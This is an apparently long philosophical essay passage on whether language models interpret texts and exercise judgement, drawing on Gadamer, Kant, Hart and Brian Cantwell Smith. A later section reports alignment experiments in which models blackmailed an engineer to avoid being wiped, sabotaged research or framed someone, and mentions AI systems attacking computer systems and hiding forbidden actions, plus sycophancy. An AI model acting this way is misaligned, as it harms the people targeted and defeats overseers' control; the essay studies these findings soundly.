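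In *The Dead End of Intentionalism*, Suther would deny that the model has intentions, however it worked. He bases intention on life, because the parts of a living thing work to keep the whole going. This may explain how creatures came to have intentions, but it's less clear why nothing else could have them. *Do LLM-based systems such as ChatGPT speak?* (2026) sorts philosophers into "superficialists", who judge a system by its outward properties, and "deepists", who want to examine its internal processes. Neither camp has a test that the other accepts, so whether the model meant anything by the tape measure remains open.

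Even if nobody meant anything by the poem, the sister could have got it wrong. If she had misread "tape measure" as "tape recorder" and decided that the ending was about their father's voice, her brother could have corrected her by pointing at the line. Perrine's tests would also work as well on this poem as on Blake's. Knapp and Michaels would have to say that she didn't interpret the poem but was moved by it as she might have been by a sunset, which is hard to believe if she could have misread it.

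An intentionalist might reply that she was asking what a person would mean by writing these lines in English. That is probably true, and it also explains how readers can understand the "plague" on Pioneer 10. But then a text needs only an imagined author to have meaning, and a reader can imagine one for a model's poem as easily as for any other. Hobbs thought this version of the 1982 argument made "intentional" just another word for "interpretable".

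The sister may still feel cheated when she learns where the poem came from. Perlow, in *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, has poet friends who concede that models can write poems on demand but insist that the verse lacks style, or emotion, "or something". For the sister, what is missing is another person who saw their father the way she did. She had taken the poem as a sign that someone else, probably her brother, shared her view of him. The lines still mean what they did before, but they are no longer evidence that anyone did.

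### What the word "meaning" names

Siraganian, Underwood, Weatherby and Bunz largely agree that language models generate text from patterns in other text, but they differ over what to call meaning. For Siraganian, as for Knapp and Michaels, meaning is what somebody does with words. For Weatherby it comes from a sign's relations to other signs, and Underwood also treats it as collective. Bunz accepts that a machine can calculate meaning, but thinks that people and things give communicated meaning a different place in the world. Collins and Skover find it in what the listener gets out of the words.

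Ordinary English allows several senses of "meaning". We ask what *mouton* means, what a rival meant by a compliment, and whether a poem means anything to us. Long Now's *On Meaning* suggests that everyday usage is shifting as people become more willing to think that meaning might consist entirely in which words occur together. This is only one writer's impression, but if it is right, appeals to what everybody means by "meaning" will become less useful.

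Some of the dispute is therefore about the word "intention", which Bewes suspects Michaels has stretched so far that it rules out hardly anything. Bewes himself thinks an author's intentions contribute to what a work means without determining it. That fits the poem about the shed, where the brother's request explains why there is a shed but had no influence on the ending. But the choice of definition can have legal consequences. Siraganian points out that if the law treated a phone's false accusation of a crime as speech, companies such as Google would gain a good deal of freedom from regulation.

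The intentionalist's standard is easy to apply when a machine interprets someone else's work. Dickinson very probably meant a sunset by her ships of purple and seas of daffodil, so a model that says "a sunset" has given the right answer, which Perrine's students and colleagues missed. If the model has no intentions, Knapp and Michaels would say that its answer only looks like an interpretation. But a reader who compares that answer with the poem and with Dickinson's letter, and then defends it in class, has interpreted the poem.

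## Whether interpreting requires a life in history and a tradition

Someone who defends a reading of Dickinson in class draws on more than the poem and a letter. She grew up speaking the language, has seen the sun go down over water, and learned from teachers what to look for in a poem. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) thought that nobody could understand a text without this kind of inheritance. He agreed with the critics of intention that a text usually means much more than its author had in mind, but he required far more of the reader than they did. If he is right, a language model might produce excellent readings without doing what a reader does.

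### What a reader brings

Gadamer's *Truth and Method* (1975; first published in German in 1960) describes readers as always guessing ahead. In Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, Alexandre Manette has spent eighteen years in the Bastille. When his daughter takes him to London, a reader may expect a story of recovery and read the next chapters in that light. But years later Manette goes back to the shoemaking he did in prison, and the reader has to reconsider what kind of story this is. For Gadamer, understanding consists of continually revising a guess about the whole in this way. Rival guesses may coexist until one fits.

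Gadamer calls such expectations prejudices, in the older sense of judgements made before all the evidence is in. He notes that German lawyers used the word for a provisional verdict. He thinks the Enlightenment turned it into an insult and so fell into a "prejudice against prejudice itself". He does not defend every prejudice, but readers can't clear theirs away beforehand because they don't know which ones they have. They find out when a text doesn't fit what they expected. Another character in the novel is a "resurrection man", and a modern reader who expects something religious soon learns that he digs up corpses to sell. The mistake shows the reader both what the phrase meant in Dickens's time and what they had assumed.

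A person's horizon is everything they can see from where they stand. One way to misread Dickens is to forget that his horizon was different from ours. Gadamer also objects to a more respectable approach, in which the reader only reconstructs how Dickens saw the world. He compares this to an oral examination, where the examiner finds out how the candidate thinks but doesn't hope to learn about the subject, and so has no reason to reconsider their own opinions. A scholar reads Dickens this way when they note that he believed oppression breeds revenge but don't ask whether he was right.

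Understanding includes asking that question, and Gadamer calls the result a fusion of horizons. The reader works out how Dickens's outlook differs from their own, then thinks about revenge from a position that takes in both. The two outlooks were already connected, because older books helped form the outlook of the people who now read them. Gadamer concludes that understanding a text includes applying it to the present, as it does when a judge reads a statute or a preacher reads a gospel.

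This kind of reading also changes the reader. Gadamer took from the historian R. G. Collingwood the idea that understanding a text means finding the question it answers. He added that a text also questions its reader, meaning that readers come to doubt their own opinions. Someone who had assumed that a prisoner is free once the door opens may no longer be sure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer* describes this as bringing oneself into question along with the subject matter. For Gadamer, experience in the strict sense always upsets an expectation, and an experienced person has been through many such upsets and is readier for the next because of them. That person ultimately learns that human beings are limited and do not control the future.

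The fusion of horizons is a persuasive description of how people read a serious book, though not of how they read a train timetable. It does not establish that nothing could interpret in any other way, which anyone using it to argue against machine interpretation would have to show.

### Skill and involvement

Gadamer built on the work of his teacher, Martin Heidegger. As Razeghi explains in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), Heidegger thought understanding was part of the way people exist in a world, rather than mainly a mental act. Interpretation, in his view, makes explicit part of what people have already grasped tacitly. His best-known example is a hammer, which a carpenter at work doesn't notice until it breaks. Similarly, a reader of Blake can pass over the word "worm" without noticing it until the poem says that the worm flies.

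The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this against the artificial intelligence of his day, which relied on explicit rules. To apply a rule, a program has to determine when the rule is relevant, and if it needs another rule for that, the rules never end. People, he said, "zero in" on what is relevant because they have a background of bodily common sense. Shakeri (2026), who shares much of Dreyfus's outlook, admits in *The Metaphysics We Train* that events proved Dreyfus partly wrong. Dreyfus often doubted that computers would beat chess champions or cope with ambiguity, and the attention mechanism in language models now picks out relevant words without anyone writing rules for relevance.

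Shakeri therefore objects instead that a model picks out what is relevant by multiplying numbers but does not care about what it finds. Because attention weights must sum to one, a word can gain weight only if others lose it, and in Shakeri's reading everything significant has to appear as an amount on a single scale. Shakeri offers this as a way of reading the mathematics and does not claim that the formula is literally a form of human existence. Taken as an argument, it is aimed at the wrong level, because a description of the carpenter's nerve cells would also contain only quantities and would leave out the hammering.

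*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) draws on Heidegger to argue that the models invent facts because they lack existential grounding in a world. But they equally lack this grounding when they get the facts right, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Four things a model may lack

Razeghi also reports that Pinell uses Gadamer to argue that language models have not acquired natural language. Pinell's reason is that people use language to engage with the world and pass on a tradition, and producing fluent text is only part of that. According to Pinell, models lack grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition, but some of these claims could be true even if others are false.

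Grounding here means a life among the things that words are about, which is more than words referring to things. Models that learn from images or use tools have some contact with things, but nothing resembling such a life. How much this matters depends on the text. No living reader was imprisoned in the Bastille, so readers know it only from documents and pictures. But most know what it is like to wait for someone, and they can use this to imagine Manette's eighteen years. A model has only what people have written about waiting. This is a real difference, although people have written a great deal about waiting, and readers themselves learn from novels about feelings they have never had.

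"Genuine understanding" seems to add little as a separate item, since the rest of the list is supposed to help decide whether models understand. Gadamer's own account is more useful because it breaks understanding into things a model might or might not do, such as having its expectations upset. As a model processes a text, it computes how probable each next token was. The standard measure of surprise at a token of probability *p* is −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, so a token with a probability of one half scores 1 bit and one with a probability of one in 1,024 scores 10. Initial training adjusts the model to lower its average surprise, and in that respect the model learns from failed expectations, as Gadamer's experienced person does.

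The model and the human reader still learn different things. Training on Dickens raises the probability the model gives to the phrase "resurrection man". The human reader comes to expect the phrase too, but also discovers that an assumption was wrong and can say which one. A model can write something similar if a user quotes the passage and asks it to reconsider, but this doesn't change its parameters, and nothing carries over to the next conversation unless the system saves a note.

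Models have a better claim to a community of discourse than Pinell allows, since people talk to them, correct them and argue with them. But Gadamer's standard concerns the quality of the exchange. He says openness to another person means accepting some things that count against me even though nobody forces me to, not slavishly doing what the other person wants. Post-training can push a model towards slavishness, because raters often prefer answers that support a user's mistake. A model that abandons a sound reading of Manette as soon as a user objects isn't open in this sense, and neither is one that never gives way. Developers can reduce slavishness, and some people are slavish too. Giving a model a shared past with other people is harder. Members of a community normally have one, so they can hold one another to what they said last year.

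Of the four, the lack of a historical tradition is the least convincing as Pinell states it. A model's training text includes far more writing from the past than any person could read. Pinell's best reply is that a tradition is more than its texts. *Hermeneutics as impediment to AI in medicine* uses Gadamer to argue similarly that people understand texts by relying on judgements they have already received, and that human language draws on resources beyond the text. For example, a student may learn from a teacher's raised eyebrow, which is never written down, that a reading of Dickens is sentimental.

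### Is language processing close reading?

In *Why Natural Language Processing is Not Reading*, Culbertson (2025) draws on Gadamer and the literary theorist Wolfgang Iser to argue that a novel's meaning emerges between the text and a close reader, who remembers earlier chapters and anticipates later ones. On her account, programs decode a text by applying the rules of its language, which would give the same meaning to everyone who knows those rules. She adds that programs retain a great deal but can't anticipate, and that they don't take into account the situation of the person asking. They also answer at once, whereas a reader needs time to revise a first impression.

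Much of this describes language models badly. Nobody gave them a grammar that assigns each sentence its meaning. Developers train them to anticipate what comes next, and Anthropic's researchers found that one prepared a rhyme before it began the line. Preparing a rhyme is still very different from wondering what will become of Manette. A fair test of that would need an unpublished novel, because a large model has almost certainly been trained on Dickens's ending. Culbertson's example of the reader's situation is someone who takes up Freud while doubting that the unconscious exists, but that person can state the doubt in the prompt. Many current models also write long drafts, with corrections, before they answer.

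Culbertson anticipates part of this reply. She says that even if a program could tailor its answer to such a reader, the reader's interests would not drive the program. People connect a book with their own lives, and may see their habits or their society differently afterward. This objection still stands after the corrections, but it concerns what reading does for the reader. Someone else can still check the resulting interpretation against the book.

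She also distinguishes true beliefs about a book from understanding it. A student who has skimmed a summary may pick the right theme from a list but have no way to choose between it and a rival. For Culbertson, understanding is an organised set of ideas that allows a person to judge such claims and deal with new cases. Apart from the word "person", nothing in this definition requires a life or a history, so it does not rule out a model, though it does count against a student who has only the model's summary.

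### Context machines

Kommers and colleagues accept much of what Gadamer says about interpretation but conclude that a "context machine" does interpret in its own way, and so faces three problems familiar from the humanities. Meaning depends on the situation, so a reader today relates to *Huckleberry Finn* differently from a nineteenth-century American reader. Several readings can be legitimate at once, and one community may value what another regards as bias. Readings also conflict, and a poem would lose much of its interest if all its ambiguities were resolved.

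This seems right as an account of the problems facing a model's output. A chatbot's explanation of *Huckleberry Finn* comes from some point of view, even if it reads as though it came from none. But Kommers and colleagues also find the three problems in the way a model generates text. They say output is plural because several next tokens may be legitimate, and ambiguous because choosing by probability preserves uncertainty. This confuses continuing a text with interpreting it. A model that could follow "dark secret" with either "love" or "life" has two ways of continuing the line, not two readings of it. Different continuations can express the same reading, and a single continuation can be open to several. The program also drops the alternatives once it has picked a token, so it doesn't preserve the uncertainty.

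In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes context in the broad sense, which includes the world people live in, from "co-text", the numerical relations between parts of a text. Models compute co-text, so calling them "context machines" may overstate what they do. Still, co-text can carry a good deal of information about the world, as GPT-3's success with colour words suggests.

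Kommers and colleagues' comparison between attention and the hermeneutic circle would be doubtful even if attention ran in both directions in every model. A program that solves sudoku also goes back and forth between the cells and the grid, and nobody thinks it is interpreting the puzzle. In the hermeneutic circle, the whole is a hypothesis about what the text means, and a detail that doesn't fit can overturn it, as the flying worm helped to overturn Staten's idea that Rose was a woman. Nothing in the formula for attention corresponds to a reading that fails in this way.

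A trained network might still use its attention layers to do something of the kind, and researchers could test for it. They would need to find an internal state that represents a reading of the whole poem, change it, and see whether the model then took "bed" literally. They would also need to show that a detail that doesn't fit the reading could overturn it. Until someone does this, the comparison is only an analogy. A positive result would support a modest account of the circle, such as Mantzavinos's suggestion that it describes how a mind searches for meaning, but not Heidegger's account, which starts from a person's involvement in a world.

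### Interpretation between a person and a model

Razeghi takes a middle position, treating a model's output as a candidate reading and reserving the word "understanding" for people, who live in history and can answer for what they say. Interpretation is then a loop in which a person asks a question from within their own situation, tests and revises the model's response, and fits it into what they already think, which affects their next question. Razeghi's main worry is that users will mistake a fluent answer for the settled meaning. The proposed safeguards include setting labelled readings side by side, prompting the model for counter-questions, and making each claim traceable to a passage.

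Kommers and colleagues also think that interpretation emerges between people and machines, so the two papers differ mainly over whether the model's contribution counts as interpretation. Razeghi settles this by definition, which is no argument against people who use the word more broadly. The idea of the loop is more valuable, because it explains how a model with no horizon could help someone's horizon to change. Suppose a reader thinks of Manette purely as a victim, then reads in a model's output that a paper Manette wrote in prison helps to condemn his son-in-law. The reader may have to rethink the whole character, whether or not the model understood the point.

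But the loop can also keep readers from engaging with the book itself. Readers discover their prejudices when something in the text doesn't fit them, and a smooth summary tends to leave out such oddities. Someone who asks only for the novel's theme may never hear about resurrection men.

### A standpoint or a record of standpoints

Gadamer thought that a tradition gives people a standpoint from which to interpret. A model that has learned the tradition from text might share that standpoint, or it might only contain a record of other people's.

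There is evidence that models have a particular viewpoint. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science*, treats a model's training data as a "distorted analogue" of the way history shapes Gadamer's reader, and reviews studies of its bias. In one, models completing Arabic sentences about food, drink or personal names gave too many Western answers, even when they had been trained only on Arabic. Another compared ten models with survey data on values from 20 countries and found that the models matched the United States best, wherever they had been developed. Gadamer says that a person without a horizon overvalues what is nearest, which for a model may largely be what is most frequent in its training data.

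*Equity Bias* (2026) treats AI systems as "interpretive agents" and argues that bias, like Gadamer's prejudice, is a necessary foundation for interpretation, which designers should bring into the open because they cannot erase it. This is only part of Gadamer's view. He also thought that a prejudice helps a reader if the text can overturn it, and that hidden prejudices make people deaf to what they read. When a model given an Arabic sentence puts a Western dish on an Arab family's table, the sentence has failed to correct the model's assumption.

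Leaning in some direction is also not enough for a standpoint. A library's stock leans towards some countries and periods, but the library has no opinion of Dickens. A model asked for a Marxist reading of *A Tale of Two Cities* and then a Christian one can produce two equally assured readings. A good teacher can also make the case for a reading she rejects, but she has a view of her own, and she may teach the book differently next year if a student gives her a reason to reconsider.

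To find out whether a model has anything comparable, researchers could look for opinions about Dickens that stay the same when the prompt is reworded, and that change in response to evidence from the novel but not to mere insistence. They would also have to check whether those changes last. Post-training can make a model's opinions more consistent, and a model can revise a reading within a conversation, but lasting changes still come mostly from developers, who decide what the next version will learn from. Absorbed text can give a model a standpoint if that only means a position from which some things are visible and others aren't. But a model that finishes *A Tale of Two Cities* and answers the next user exactly as before doesn't have a standpoint if it must be something a reader can lose by reading a book.

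## Whether judgement requires caring about the outcome

Someone who can change her mind about revenge by reading Dickens has something at stake in the book, and some philosophers think that nobody can judge without a stake of this kind. An older argument for separating judgement from calculation, which Immanuel Kant gave in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), concerns what it takes to apply a rule and doesn't mention stakes.

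### Kant's regress

Kant described judgement as the ability to tell whether a particular thing falls under a rule. A doctor may know every rule of medicine and still fail to recognise a disease in a particular patient. A second rule about when to apply the first wouldn't remove the need for judgement, because the doctor would need judgement to apply the second rule too. If every rule needed another rule to apply it, nobody could ever start, so at some point people must apply a rule without consulting another. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise and sharpen with examples, but can't learn as a set of instructions.

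The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958, a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Suppose the council defines a vehicle as anything on wheels that carries people or goods. That settles the bicycle, but it also bans prams and wheelchairs. If the council then exempts mobility aids, someone has to decide whether the exemption covers a man with a sore knee on an electric scooter. Each addition removes some doubts but introduces new general words that somebody has to apply. Hart later made the same point about the principles courts use to interpret statutes, which can reduce uncertainty but can't remove it because they are general rules too.

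Hart thought that a rule at least has a core of clear cases. His critic Lon Fuller imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in a park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the memorial would break a rule against vehicles in the park. To decide, people have to think about what the rule is for, which isn't in its wording.

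In all these cases the concept is already there, and the question is whether something falls under it. Kant later called this determining judgement. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) he contrasted it with reflecting judgement, in which a person has only the particular case and must find a concept for it. A park keeper might feel that drones, loudspeakers and hoverboards are a nuisance in the same way before she can say what they have in common. If she decides that they all force other visitors to stay alert, she has found a concept that no rule gave her. A reader who works out that Dickinson's purple ships belong to a sunset has done something similar. Kant's main example was beauty. Someone who calls a rose beautiful can't derive this from a rule, yet expects other people to agree.

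### What the regress shows about machines

A computer doesn't get stuck in Kant's regress. Suppose a program counts anything with an engine and a weight above 50 kilograms as a vehicle. It needs no further rule for comparing two weights, because its circuits do the comparison. The regress therefore shows that no list of rules can include everything that applying them well requires, not that machines can't apply rules. The program would turn away an ambulance, and if the programmer added an exception for ambulances, it would still turn away the memorial truck. Somebody also has to tell the program what has an engine and what doesn't, and that person may be doing much of the judging. Dreyfus's objection that a program would need endless rules about relevance was in effect Kant's regress, and it was a good objection to programs made of explicit rules.

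The objection is much weaker against trained networks. Developers can train a network on thousands of labelled pictures without defining a vehicle, and the network then classifies new pictures without applying a stated rule. This is close to what Kant said about judgement, since the network improves through practice on examples.

A defender of Kant could answer that the network's internal values add up to one enormous rule, because together they fix an output for every input. But if that counts as following a rule, a human judge might be following one too, given by a complete description of the judge's brain. Kant's argument is about rules that a judge consults, and the network doesn't consult any. The regress therefore gives no reason to deny that a network can judge. It also doesn't suggest that a network judges well, and one trained only on traffic could easily get the memorial wrong.

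A network that can only answer "vehicle" or "not a vehicle" is limited to Kant's first kind of judgement, but a language model is not, because it can describe a case in any words. It might well propose the park keeper's concept if asked what is wrong with drones, loudspeakers and hoverboards in a park. It would be hard to tell whether the model, or indeed the park keeper, had worked out the concept or had met it in a council's published minutes.

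### Smith's reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a stronger claim in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He denied that trained networks could judge, though he thought they represented the world better than hand-written rules did. The number of islands in a bay, for example, depends on how much detail one includes, and often nothing settles whether a particular rock is an island. Networks can register such detail without first dividing everything into distinct objects.

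Brian Cantwell Smith called what computers do reckoning, and Keer (2022) quotes his definition in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*. A reckoning system handles representations in ways that make sense to us, but it does not understand what they are about or hold them accountable to the world. Smith described judgement as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and likened it to phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom.

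In Smith's best example, you tell a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, and just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. A quick swap might fool anyone, but Smith says the computer can't even distinguish the description "what is in the drive" from the particular stick you had in mind, so for the computer there has been no mistake.

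The argument behind the example has three steps. First, judging something requires being willing to revise or abandon any description that doesn't match it, which Smith calls deferring to the world. Second, a mismatch is a mistake only for someone to whom the difference matters. Third, nothing matters to a computer, so it cannot judge, however well it reckons.

Smith's USB stick example is less convincing now than it was in 2019. If a user tells a language model with control of a computer about the swap, it can explain that the file went to the wrong stick and check the serial number next time. At least in what it writes and does, it can draw the distinction that Smith said a computer could not draw. His argument then depends mostly on its second step. When a model runs a program it has written, sees a test fail and rewrites the code, it treats the failure as a mistake in every way that shows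 in its behaviour. Smith could say that the failure matters only to the people who want the program. That may be true, but we would still need a reason to think that the mattering is part of judging and does not just accompany it in people.

Keer has a related difficulty. She finds some of Smith's ideas quite specific, but others seem to her like placeholders for a future theory, and she can't tell how the technical notion of taking an object as an object connects with wisdom and virtue. A system might be able to take objects as objects without having wisdom or virtue. For example, it could keep track of which USB stick is which without knowing whether it should copy the file.

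The philosopher John Haugeland had put the third step more bluntly in 1979, writing that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing programs meant to understand language, as Schank's were. Haugeland thought that following a story often depends on a reader's sense that their own life can go well or badly. A reader who has been ashamed can see why a character lies to hide a debt. If this is a prediction that systems without such a life will miss the point of stories, it looks doubtful, since language models readily explain why an ashamed person lies. Haugeland could reply that the models learned this from people who did care. That would explain their success, but it would also concede that a system can benefit from other people's caring without caring itself.

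### Mitchell's defence

In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) thinks Smith's claims still hold for language models. He wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had "even begun to wrestle" with what developing judgement would involve, and she says this remains true. She quotes the philosopher Margaret Boden, who said robots won't take over "because they couldn't care less". Chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires, but Mitchell thinks they have none because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

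Mitchell adds a second argument, which doesn't depend on caring. She takes it from a 2021 paper by Deb Raji and others, who retell a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. After rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Mitchell says that however much data an AI system learns from, there will be something outside that data that it can't reliably deal with. People manage because they are involved in the world and can make sense of new situations.

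These arguments need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether models cope with new situations, and the answer can change from one year to the next. If a model handled every new case well, Mitchell's second argument would fail, but Smith could still say that the model was only reckoning. A model that cared deeply about the outcome might also cope very badly with unfamiliar situations.

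Smith said he was terrified that people would rely on reckoning in situations that need judgement, a worry the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had raised in the 1970s. He was also terrified that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect less than judgement from one another. Smith did not offer a test for telling which situations need judgement, so his first fear is hard to act on.

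### Would a judge who cared decide any better?

One reply to Smith is that caring explains why people bother to judge, not how good their verdicts are. Suppose two officials decide whether the man with the sore knee may ride his scooter in the park. The first cares about the man and the other visitors, and the second is indifferent to them. Both notice that the scooter is slow, that the paths are wide and that the man can't otherwise reach the lake, and both let him in. The second official's decision doesn't seem worse.

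But there may be a good reason we think of the official who cares as the better judge. She is more likely to ask how fast the scooter goes, or to notice that the path to the lake runs past a playground. Caring directs people's attention, and a bored judge misses things. This is a good reason to want human judges who care. It supports a conclusion about machines only if nothing else could direct a machine's attention to the playground, which we can test.

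Smith could also say that judgement includes taking responsibility for a verdict as well as getting it right. If so, the bored official didn't really judge, and neither does a machine. Anyone may use the word this way, but then people often fail to judge too, as Smith accepted when he called judgement a standard to which human thinking should aspire. A council choosing between a bored official and a machine would need to know how often each makes mistakes and how bad they are, and knowing that the official is capable of caring wouldn't help much.

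Some moral theories also have little room for Smith's distinction. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, would judge the scooter case by estimating everyone's gains and losses. Thomas Hobbes said in the seventeenth century that reason is "nothing but reckoning". Smith's view fits more naturally with existentialism, which makes a person's commitments central to how they ought to live. A reader who doesn't already share that outlook needs an argument for it.

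### Impartiality

People often want a judge who has nothing at stake. An official who owns a scooter-hire business, for example, should let somebody else make decisions about scooters. Kant asked for a similar detachment in judgements of beauty, which he thought must not depend on any interest in whether the thing exists. If someone is asked whether a palace is beautiful and replies that he disapproves of rulers who waste the people's labour on such things, he may be right, but he hasn't answered the question. Kant's requirement might seem to favour a machine, although he also thought that a judgement of beauty rests on a feeling of pleasure.

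Smith could answer this objection because he defined judgement as dispassionate. Mitchell explains that he meant fair, unbiased and open-minded, but with a commitment to the world that he called a "dispassionate passion". A good judge doesn't care which side wins but does care about getting the decision right. This distinction is sound, so the owner of the scooter business isn't a counterexample to Smith. But it also weakens Smith's claim that a judge must have something at stake. A retired judge who hears a dispute between strangers in another country may have nothing to lose either way, and she can still care about deciding it correctly.

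A machine with no stake in the outcome can still be biased. A language model gains nothing when it agrees with a user, but post-training can push it towards agreement. If the man with the scooter describes his own case to such a model, he may get a more favourable verdict than the visitors he nearly ran over would.

### A constitution that relies on judgement

At least one developer says it is trying to train judgement, so Mitchell's view that nobody has begun to work on it is open to challenge. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to think and act, and which it uses in training them. *Claude's Constitution* compares guiding a model by rules with relying on its judgement. Clear rules make a model's behaviour more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make the model harder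 to manipulate. But rules don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Judgement can adapt to new situations, but it is less predictable and harder for people to evaluate.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement to rules, and compare Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. They also worry that if developers taught Claude, for example, always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this wouldn't help, it might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules.

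Kant would have pointed out that broad principles need more judgement than specific rules do. It is even harder to tell what "be honest" requires in a particular case than what "no vehicles in the park" does. So the document can't supply the judgement needed to apply it, and any judgement Claude has must come from training. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who is its main author, seems to take a similar view. In an interview with Valentine (2026), *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, she says that developers should at least teach models to be good the way we teach people.

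The constitution treats caring as necessary. Askell and colleagues define good values as "genuine care and ethical motivation" together with the practical wisdom to apply them. Lawfare describes the result as Aristotelian to its core, and practical wisdom is what Smith had in mind when he compared judgement to phronesis. Anthropic and Smith therefore largely agree about what good judgement would be, but disagree about whether training a language model could produce it. The constitution states what Anthropic wants, which is not evidence that it has succeeded. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document. They also keep some absolute prohibitions and ask Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its reasoning, because training might have given it bad values without anyone noticing.

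### Which training carried over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well different kinds of training work by putting models into fictional dilemmas with an incentive to do something wrong. In one, a model has access to a company's emails, which reveal that an engineer called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can blackmail him or accept being wiped. In other scenarios, the incentive is to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

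The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also discussed its values and explained why it was refusing, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this training data, it fell to about 1%.

A third set of examples worked equally well with 28 times less text, though it looked quite unlike the test. In these examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, for instance on settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

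The advice also improved the model's behaviour in a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was trained on such dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the models that followed it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

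These results are good evidence that what a model learns in one setting can affect its behaviour in a very different one, and that models learn more from examples that come with reasons. They also fit Kant's view that examples sharpen judgement. They are weaker evidence that the model can decide hard cases, because hardly anyone would need judgement to see that the explicit rule against blackmail applies to Kyle's case. The tests measured whether the model would do the right thing under pressure, which is more like keeping a car out of the park when nobody is looking than deciding whether the memorial truck is allowed in.

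They also don't show that the model cares. The reasons in the training examples were explanations written for a user, and such explanations can be inaccurate, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it described how it did addition. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4, before this extra training, misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour seemed to depend partly on playing the character of Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think". We would doubt that a person cared about honesty if their honesty depended on which name we used for them.

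Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some training carries over and some doesn't, but it suggests that the successes were not typical.

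Smith might say that we should expect this from a system that doesn't care, since a person who is committed to something carries that commitment from one situation to the next. But people are inconsistent too. Someone can be scrupulously honest with friends and cheat on their taxes, and we don't usually conclude that they are incapable of judgement, only that their honesty with friends is weak evidence of honesty on their tax return. Likewise, a council that wanted a model to decide who may ride a scooter in the park would have to test it on decisions of that kind.

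## Where arbitrariness enters interpretation, in people and in machines

A council that tested a model on scooter cases might find that it let one rider in on Monday and turned away another with exactly the same story on Tuesday. Most people would call that arbitrary. Critics of computers also use the word for two other faults: that a program's symbols stand for whatever its users say they do, and that nothing controls the step from counting words to interpreting them. A machine could have any of these faults without the others, and so could a person. (When Saussure called the link between a word and its concept arbitrary, he meant something different again, which is true of everyone who speaks a language.)

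### What a program is about

In *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978), Fodor pointed out that a computer simulating a game of chess and another simulating the Six-Day War of 1967 could go through exactly the same internal steps. Suppose a program keeps an eight-by-eight grid of numbers and moves a 9 into a cell that held a 1. One user may read this as a queen taking a pawn, while another, with a different key, reads it as a tank column taking a village, and nothing in the arithmetic favours either reading.

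The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a Soviet short story from 1961 in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they are told that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, which they could not have worked out from the numbers alone. If Fodor is right, the same work could in principle have been about something else, given a different key to the numbers.

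Searle went further in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), arguing that a physical object runs a program only relative to an observer. He claimed that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a 1980s word processor. An observer could therefore describe the wall as running WordStar. If this is correct, functionalists define the mind by something that physical objects don't have in their own right. The argument would also defeat the reply that a running computer, unlike a program on a shelf, is more than syntax.

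Anyone can make a wall "run" a program that goes through state A, then B, then A again. They watch the wall for three seconds and label its condition A in the first second, B in the second, and A in the third, whatever those conditions are. The wall has "run" the program only because someone chose the labels after seeing what happened.

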